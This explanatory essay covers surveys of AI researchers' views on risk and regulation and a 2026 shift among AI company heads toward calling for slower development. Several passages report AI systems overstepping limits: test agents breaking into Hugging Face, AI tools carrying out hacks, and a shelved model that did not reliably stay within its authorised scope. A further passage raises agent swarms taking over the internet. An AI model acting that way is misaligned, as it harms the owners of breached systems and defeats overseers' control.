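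On average, respondents guessed their colleagues' support for regulation accurately, but many individual guesses were wrong. Thirty-one per cent guessed that fewer than a fifth of their colleagues would be in favour, when about two-fifths were, and others must have guessed too high to balance them. Someone who believes that nearly everyone in the field opposes regulation may well keep quiet about supporting it.

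Researchers misjudged their colleagues most on other subjects. They overestimated support for scaling, the approach companies such as OpenAI had bet on, guessing 47 per cent when the actual figure was 17. They also thought their colleagues were gloomier about the field's effect on the world than they were, so they weren't simply overestimating everybody's enthusiasm. Both guesses were closer to 50 per cent than the true figures, as guesses by uncertain people would be, although the 30-point error on scaling is large.

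These results predate ChatGPT's release by six months. They come from 327 people who had recently published at least two papers in the field, about 5 per cent of those eligible. Nearly three-quarters of the respondents were academics, and 37 per cent had heard about the survey on Twitter. Nobody seems to have asked AI researchers the same two questions since "doomer" became a common insult.

### A 10 per cent risk and a 3 per cent worry

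Other surveys have asked researchers only for their own views. The longest-running series comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. It began in 2016, about a year after Andrew Ng compared fears of evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The typical respondent took the danger more seriously than Ng had. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that machines able to outperform people would have an "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as human extinction.

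AI Impacts sent out the latest round of its survey in December 2024, and the results appeared in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The median estimate had risen to 10 per cent and the mean was 18 per cent, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio. But *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a University College London survey of more than 4,000 researchers, found that only about 3 per cent named existential risk as their main worry.

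| | AI Impacts | O’Donovan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date of survey | December 2024 | June and July 2024 |
| Invitations | 19,874 people who had published in six leading conferences and journals | 99,516 people who had posted papers on AI online |
| Response | 10% replied | 7.6% started, 5.3% finished |
| Answers analysed | 1,580 | 4,260 |
| Question | What is the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power? | What one thing most worries you about AI? |
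| Result | Median 10%, mean 18% | 3.4% named existential risk |

The two results are compatible. A homeowner may worry most about the damp in his cellar, but he can still estimate the chance of a fire and probably has insurance against one. Similarly, a researcher can put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent and still worry more about faked videos, which already exist and which he sees every week.

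Each way of asking has its own bias. A question about extinction suggests the idea even to people who had never considered it, and requires them to give a number. An open question about "one thing" captures only what comes to mind first. The researchers in London also sorted the answers into narrow categories. Another 4 per cent of answers were about keeping AI aligned and under control, and smaller groups mentioned superintelligent AI, a loss of human agency or AI being unsafe in some unspecified way. Together with existential risk, these categories make up at most 12 per cent of answers, which is still a small minority but well above 3 per cent. The true total may be lower because one answer could fall into several categories.

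Respondents in both surveys ranked their worries similarly. Portfolio reports that 83 per cent of AI Impacts' respondents thought AI helping to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 per cent for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. In the London survey, the most common answers were malicious use (10.6 per cent), misuse (9.9 per cent) and misinformation (8.8 per cent). Only 1 per cent worried most that progress might stall or pause.

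O'Donovan and colleagues criticise AI Impacts for treating researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and point out that the organisation focuses on existential risk. AI Impacts has replied to the charge that its wording produced the result. In 2023 it asked about extinction or something similar in four ways, and its *FAQ* reports a median of 5 per cent for three of them and 10 per cent for the other. That is a good answer about the median, but wording affects other figures more. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the published paper on that survey, reports that the share of researchers who put the risk at 10 per cent or more ranged from 38 to 51 per cent, depending on the question.

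Forecasts of when AI will match people vary even more with the wording. In the 2024 survey, researchers thought there was an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead when machines could take over every occupation, the date was 2098. The questions sound much the same, but the answers differ by 56 years. The researchers can't have very precise probabilities in mind, so the 10 per cent is better read as "not negligible" than as a measurement.

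Low response rates add more uncertainty. About half of AI Impacts' respondents put the risk at 10 per cent or more. If only a third of the people who didn't respond would have said the same, the true share would be about 35 per cent. Nobody knows whether worried researchers are more likely to answer a survey about AI's future than those who think the subject is silly.

### What researchers want done

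Asking researchers what the field should do is a better way to find out whether they scorn caution than asking how dangerous AI is, since a person can think a risk is real and still find the people who talk about it tiresome. Portfolio reports that 72 per cent of AI Impacts' respondents in 2024 wanted more safety research, up from 47 per cent in 2016. A separate survey in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) put the share at 68 per cent. Respondents were asked whether they wanted more safety research than there was at the time. Safety research grew a lot over those years, so researchers who still wanted more in 2024 were asking for more than their predecessors had asked for.

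However, the question is easy to agree with. The 2021 paper described AI safety as making systems "more robust, more trustworthy, and better at behaving in accordance with the operator's intentions", a kind of caution that was already respectable and that hardly any engineer would oppose.

Among AI researchers, support for slower progress was about as common as support for faster progress. AI Impacts asked researchers which pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic. In 2024, 34 per cent chose a faster pace than the current one, 34 per cent a slower one and 29 per cent no change. The share choosing "much slower" had risen from 5 to 9 per cent.

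Opinion may have moved since, but the newer evidence is thin. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the website Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in October 2026, and almost 40 per cent wanted the development of the most advanced systems to slow down. Even with a perfectly random sample, a survey of that size could easily be wrong by 9 or 10 points, so the true share could still be about a third, as before. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping. This may be the same survey with both answers counted together.

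In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field asked more directly about attitudes to safety. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers with papers at the NeurIPS conference, and received 111 responses. In his summary, 78 per cent agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" (77 in his table of results). Only 17 per cent agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. The few respondents from industry rejected that statement more firmly than the academics did.

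But 43 per cent also thought that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks of AI, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. A researcher can consistently want colleagues to take a danger seriously and think that the people best known for warning about it exaggerate. Such a researcher could sincerely laugh at a joke about doomers and still support a careful colleague.

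Field suggests that some scepticism about AI safety comes from not having read about it. He asked respondents about instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal would give an AI reason to seek resources, which Bostrom's paperclip example illustrates. He writes in his summary that only 21 per cent had heard of it, but in his results 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well. Another 63 per cent had never heard of it or knew only the name, and the remaining 16 per cent or so knew a little. Familiarity was still low for one of the main arguments in the debate.

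People who knew the idea were less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), and it might exist because worried people read more about the risks. Field also gave each respondent a short text to read, either a warning about AI from Stuart Russell or another writer, or an ordinary news article that didn't mention extinction. None of the texts clearly changed people's minds. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the result gives little support to the view that sceptics would become more concerned if they knew the arguments. Field did the work during an AI safety fellowship and recruited most of his safety researchers from it, so the sample probably leans a little towards concern.

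### Are researchers more relaxed than the public?

In October 2025 YouGov polled 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News, asking how likely AI was to destroy humanity. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53 per cent said it was somewhat or very likely, and 63 per cent said the same about AI becoming too advanced for humans to control. Yet 85 per cent of respondents who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

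That 53 per cent is a share of people, while the researchers' median of 10 per cent is a probability, so the two figures don't show that the public is five times as frightened. Someone who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of losing everything might reasonably tick "somewhat likely" or "not very likely".

Even identical wording gives very different results in different groups. In July 2023, 70 per cent of American voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A year later, only about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Harvard students may be less alarmed than voters in general, or opinion may have changed between the polls.

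Researchers differ from the public more clearly over AI's benefits than over its harms. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 56 per cent of AI experts expected AI to be good for the United States over the next twenty years, but only 17 per cent of the public did. O’Donovan and colleagues found that 9 per cent of researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28 per cent of the British public in an official survey. These two groups largely agreed about the harms, and disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime were the top three for both.

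Researchers seem both hopeful and worried about AI. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Luye Bao and two co-authors found that 41 per cent of AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public. Bao's team classed about one scientist in ten as sceptical, compared with a quarter of the public. A group like this has reasons to resent both an advocate who talks only about extinction and an investor who says slowing AI down is murder.

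### The people nobody has surveyed

The surveys mostly leave out researchers at frontier developers, whose scorn matters most. University and research-institute staff made up 77 per cent of the respondents in London. AI Impacts thinks its sample probably has too few researchers from frontier developers, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where it finds people to survey. Specialist panels have the same problem. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected the views of 272 experts on AI risk, of whom nine worked for a frontier developer.

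In autumn 2026 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risks, published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Neel Nanda of DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10 per cent or more, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, compared the chance to a coin toss. Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts. It admits that they aren't representative and that too many are from safety teams, according to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

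Those twelve people and the more than 1,300 who signed the employees' letter of July 2026 show plenty of concern inside the companies. But they spoke openly, so they tell us little about colleagues who say nothing. A silent engineer may fear losing his job, or he may think the signatories are wrong.

There is even less evidence about founders and investors. The 2017 survey of technology entrepreneurs was about regulation in general, and Jasmine Sun's conversations at parties didn't sample any defined group. It is plausible that many people in the industry secretly admire caution, but so far nobody has measured how many do, and in the only test among researchers, they were well aware of what their colleagues thought.

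### How to find out

To settle whether AI researchers privately share the scorn for caution, a survey would need random samples of staff at frontier developers, academic researchers, startup founders and venture capital partners. The developers would have to give an outside pollster their staff lists, or only volunteers would take part. The survey should describe a colleague who asks to delay a release by two months for safety tests, and ask respondents whether they would think more or less of him. General questions about AI risk would help little, because scorn is a judgement of people. The survey should also ask about a colleague who publicly supports a law requiring the tests, since the industry seems to object more to that.

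Everyone would then guess how their own group had answered, with a small prize for accuracy. Comparing the guesses with the answers would reveal any pluralistic ignorance.

Preference falsification is harder to detect, because someone who hides his opinion from colleagues may not trust a pollster either. Pollsters can get around this with a list experiment. They show half of the respondents three harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. The other half see the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I would think less of a colleague who asked for a delay". If the first half agree with 1.5 statements on average and the second half with 1.9, about 40 per cent must agree with the sensitive one, though nobody has revealed his own answer. If only 20 per cent agree when asked directly, some are hiding their scorn. A second list could test for hidden respect in the same way. The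 method needs a large sample, because even with 500 people in each half, the estimate could be out by about 10 points either way.

Finally, the pollster could tell half of the respondents the true results and see whether they behaved differently from the rest, for example by signing a public statement in favour of safety delays. If most staff would respect the cautious colleague but think hardly anyone else would, learning the truth might be enough to make them speak up, as it helped change what the men in Riyadh did. If most would think less of the colleague, the scorn is sincere, and publishing the figure could make his position worse.

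## What made calls to slow down acceptable among AI leaders in 2026?

People can also learn what their colleagues will tolerate by watching what happens to the first few who speak. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, but in September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI companies must slow down. Within days the heads of three rival companies had publicly backed him. This looked like a norm cascade, a rapid change in public behaviour in which each person who breaks a norm makes it easier for the next person to break it.

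### How one person can hold up a crowd

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978), a sociologist's paper, uses riots to show how a cascade can start or fail. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. In its example, 100 people are milling around in a square, one with each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window without waiting for anyone else. That is enough for the person with a threshold of 1 to join in, the two of them are enough for the person with a threshold of 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

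If the second person's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins in because everyone else is waiting for at least two people to act. The two crowds are almost identical, yet a reporter would describe the first as radicals and the second as respectable citizens with one troublemaker among them. Granovetter therefore warned against inferring what people want from what a crowd does.

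In general, if r people are rioting now, the number rioting a moment later is

F(r) = the number of people whose threshold is r or less

and the riot grows as long as F(r) is larger than r. In the first crowd it always is. When 40 people are rioting, for example, 41 people have thresholds of 40 or less. In the second crowd growth stops at once, because when one person is rioting, only one person has a threshold of 1 or less.

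Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, describe a group in which everyone is eager to act but nobody does, because each person has a threshold of 1, meaning they will act only after one other person has. But when Macy and Evtushenko made their simulated people slightly unpredictable, groups with too few instigators could still get started.

If calls for a slowdown spread like this, the first speakers should be people who have little to lose or feel very strongly. Granovetter similarly expected teachers with tenure to be more willing to strike than teachers without it. Opinion would seem to turn within days, even if hardly anyone had changed their mind. A minor event could also have a very large effect. In the second crowd, lowering one person's threshold from 2 to 1 brings 99 more people into the riot.

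### From Hinton's departure to Amodei's essay

Geoffrey Hinton was well placed to speak early because he was 75 and already famous when he left Google in May 2023. He said he wanted to talk about AI's dangers without having to consider how this affected the company. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI that same month, but didn't offer to slow down.

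In spring 2026 the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model made some government officials change course. Trump had revoked Joe Biden's order on safety testing on his first day back in office. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, a column by a writer whose fiancé works at Anthropic, describes how an administration that had sneered at AI safety began discussing a formal review of new models before release. Google, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to give the government early access to their models.

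In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. The same month, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the letter asking the US government to support work on tools for a deliberate slowdown. One version lists 1,171 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. In 2024, only one current employee of any AI company had signed the letter on the right to warn under his own name. The new letter was much easier to sign because it accused no company and some of the signatories' bosses had signed it too.

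John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed the letter because it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. An engineer who had only suspected that her colleagues were worried could be sure of it after reading the list of names, and could mention her own worries without wondering how they would react.

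Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, having worked on pretraining there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. Many people at OpenAI hadn't really taken in what was at stake, he said, while people at Anthropic understood it but felt they had to win the race because nobody else would be careful. He also said that executives who choose sensible phrases for the press admit their fear in private. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him within a day, in the post that put the risk of extinction above 10 per cent (CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). Hubinger added that he thought the risk from present models was low and that he was worried about AI that improves itself, according to Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*

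In an essay published four days after the resignation, Amodei argued for slowing down but did not ask anyone to stop training models. He said AI had been improving much faster since about that summer because it was helping to build its own successors. The break-in at Hugging Face also made him fear that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet. He wanted outside evaluators to have the same sort of access as employees, and Anthropic promised this immediately. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, and governments to seek an understanding with authoritarian states.

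Sam Altman agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk replied only "Dario is right". Neither man endorsed the whole plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Demis Hassabis said the essay pointed towards the right path, though the details needed work, and he connected it with Google DeepMind's own proposal for a standards body (Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*). Mark Zuckerberg did not join them. According to ETV Bharat, he implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, and said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

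Much of this fits the threshold model. Hinton had little to lose, and Coxon felt strongly enough to give up his shares. Hubinger had a job to lose, but he worked at the company least likely to fire him for talking about danger. Altman and Musk spoke after a rival had gone first. But the order doesn't fit neatly, since Amodei signed the employees' letter before Coxon resigned. Hinton's departure also set off no such cascade among company heads for three years. The lack of someone with the next threshold in 2023 could explain that, but nobody measured thresholds beforehand, so any outcome could be explained the same way. The model also gives everyone equal weight, and Altman's agreement surely mattered more than an unknown engineer's.

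### Why in 2026?

Amodei says the evidence changed. He argues that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because researchers couldn't have used the extra time well. Models then could hardly deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack, so using them to study dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 researchers had plenty of bad behaviour to examine. His explanation is plausible, and it also let executives who had ignored the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause change their position without admitting a mistake. But it doesn't fully answer the letter, because legislators could have used those six months to write laws even if researchers had learned little.

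The officials' reversal is good evidence that the danger itself mattered, because they had publicly mocked such warnings and risked looking foolish by acting on them.

But the break-in had been public knowledge since July, and Altman and Musk waited until the day Amodei published his essay to speak up. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks, and the company had already paused some training in August, so he seems to have been persuaded some time before he said so. Company heads also had more than one reason to wait for each other. They risked embarrassment if they spoke up alone, as an engineer would, but their companies could also lose their lead if they slowed down alone. Agreement from a rival reduces both risks, so we can't tell from the replies how much of the earlier silence came from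 fear of scorn and how much from competition.

Fear of lawsuits is a weaker explanation for what they said. CBS News reports that Anthropic and Meta also admitted that their AI tools had carried out hacks, so Zuckerberg had reason to worry about claims too, yet he didn't call for a slowdown. A public warning can also hurt a defendant. If a company's agents take over thousands of computers, the victims' lawyers will quote Amodei's essay to show that he foresaw the danger. He also wants any new law to leave companies liable for the harm they cause, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Legal risk better explains quiet precautions such as Meta's delay.

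Money was another factor. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, suspected that some of the warnings that week were "PR and marketing" (International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*). Musk also had a financial interest, since Anthropic was a major customer of his data centres.

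On the day of Amodei's essay, Altman said it would be "ill-advised" for OpenAI to sell shares that year, given the concerns about safety. This may have been less of a sacrifice than it seemed, because his finance chief had told employees in August that a sale could come as early as 2027, according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*.

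Amodei published a longer list of demands eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, which suggests that the share sale may not have been his main motive. It doesn't rule that motive out, because a listed company still has to please investors. But money is a poor explanation for Coxon, and it can't explain why more than a thousand employees of competing companies signed the same letter. It may better explain why executives wanted a slowdown that would bind their rivals too.

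### The reaction against safety advocates

The government still mocked people who asked for precautions, a few months after adopting some of those precautions itself. In September, Trump wrote that fears of AI "taking over the World" were "a HOAX", and the White House shared a post from a Pentagon account saying that America wanted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Axios reported that Trump also said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

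In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, published in the newsletter Model Republic on 25 September, Johnston (2026) tried to find out who was responsible for a wave of similar attacks online. Using AI tools and keyword searches, he collected more than 10,000 posts from X and identified dozens of accounts spreading the attacks. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety with the "woke left" and criticising METR. Each rose sharply right after Coxon's resignation, which by then had been viewed 173 million times.

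Johnston concluded that much of the activity came from an overlapping group of accounts with ties to the industry or the White House. They included Andreessen Horowitz, the All-In podcast and the political committee Leading the Future. He also found active critics with no known ties to the industry, including a few on the left who think the warnings are hype.

Johnston has a stake in the argument, since he runs the Midas Project, one of the non-profits that OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025. He concedes that many well-funded groups are working hard to publicise AI risk, and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism. His evidence shows that people with a financial or political interest were prominent in the attacks, but not that they coordinated them. A thread with 173 million views would provoke many simultaneous replies without anyone organising them. He also chose accounts because they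 were making these arguments, so we can't use his sample to estimate what share of all the criticism came from the industry. And he didn't do the same count for accounts on his own side.

The attacks could still have slowed the cascade. An engineer who was waiting for twenty colleagues to speak up might wait for forty after the first few were called cultists.

### What the companies did

Between August and December, OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some work but kept releasing models. In late September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. By 19 November OpenAI had released two newer models, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195*.

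| When | What the company held back | What it released |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some training, for two weeks | GPT-6 Astra, from 3 September |
| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models; the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, in November |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model, until January | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November |

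These pauses required some sacrifice, since a shelved model earns nothing and OpenAI had already planned to release the one it shelved. But each pause was short, and customers had a new model to buy within weeks.

Anthropic's delay is hard to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the training begin. The blogger still believes that Anthropic moved something, because it told investors about a delay of more than a month in its prospectus, filed on 26 October, where a false statement could get it into legal trouble. He also thinks six weeks is a small sacrifice for a company that had held back Mythos from February to June. Amodei, however, calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals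 training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

The essay of 30 November was more specific than the first. Amodei set out principles for a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would let regulators block a model whose safeguards were inadequate for its abilities. The law would also limit how fast AI could improve itself. For 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model, a company couldn't use it to develop the next one, except for safety work. Anthropic would try a voluntary version with a wait of only 14 days.

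The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thought the 14-day wait was extremely feeble. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) returns to his earlier comparison of the industry to a car doing 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had thought Amodei was offering to slow down to 50, but now thinks it was more like 85. He considers six more generations of Claude an optimistic guess at how long self-improving AI would take to reach the level he fears, and a wait after each would gain Anthropic 84 days in total. The short wait is easier to defend as a trial of whether the rule works. Amodei did call it an experiment, but that also means Anthropic can end it whenever it likes.

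Investors didn't seem to mind the essay. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent, to $98.85, in early trading that day, after falling below their initial price of $83 the week before, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, citing Reuters. But index funds also had to buy the shares that day, so the rise isn't good evidence that investors reward caution.

METR found that development at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Its 11 weeks at the company must have begun by late August, before Amodei published his first essay, so its researchers were measuring the acceleration he had complained about. The finding still looked like proof of hypocrisy, and ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) presented it that way. It does show that his essay had not yet slowed his own company much. OpenAI published richer data on its own research later that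 month and found only a small increase on a similar measure, according to Mother Jones, so the acceleration may also be less widespread than Amodei suggested.

The companies kept at least part of their promise about evaluators. Anthropic said it was giving six METR staff employee-like access, and OpenAI announced "at least some form" of the same thing, as Mowshowitz puts it in *AI #197*. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of the board. Trump called it "morally binding", meaning that no court can enforce it. These measures provide oversight but don't limit how fast a company can go. The same day, according to the Associated Press, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI.

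### Who changed, and who didn't

The norm has changed most among the heads of frontier developers. In Bicchieri's terms, their empirical expectations have changed, because each has now seen rivals call for a slower pace and stay in business. The kind of slowdown that has become acceptable applies to everyone and keeps the leading companies ahead. None of them has taken up Coxon's suggestion that the world may need a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities, and Amodei still rejects a pause.

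The change could also reverse. In the version of the threshold model that Macy and Evtushenko tested, people can drop out of a riot as well as join it, and each person who leaves makes it easier for the next to leave. If Altman stopped talking about pacing because OpenAI had fallen behind, Musk would have less reason to continue.

It has become normal for employees to sign a general statement about the pace of AI development, especially when their boss has signed it, but not to criticise their own employer. OpenAI dismissed three outspoken safety researchers within a few weeks of Altman's reply to Amodei. Whatever the true reason, the dismissals probably discouraged their colleagues from speaking out.

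Founders and venture capitalists show little sign of having changed their views. Andreessen Horowitz took part in the September attacks, and the investors who met in November were more interested in the price of computing power and in sounding optimistic. Although they had read the same news as everyone else, fewer of the people they admire had spoken up for slowing down, and the best-known investors who did speak mostly opposed it.
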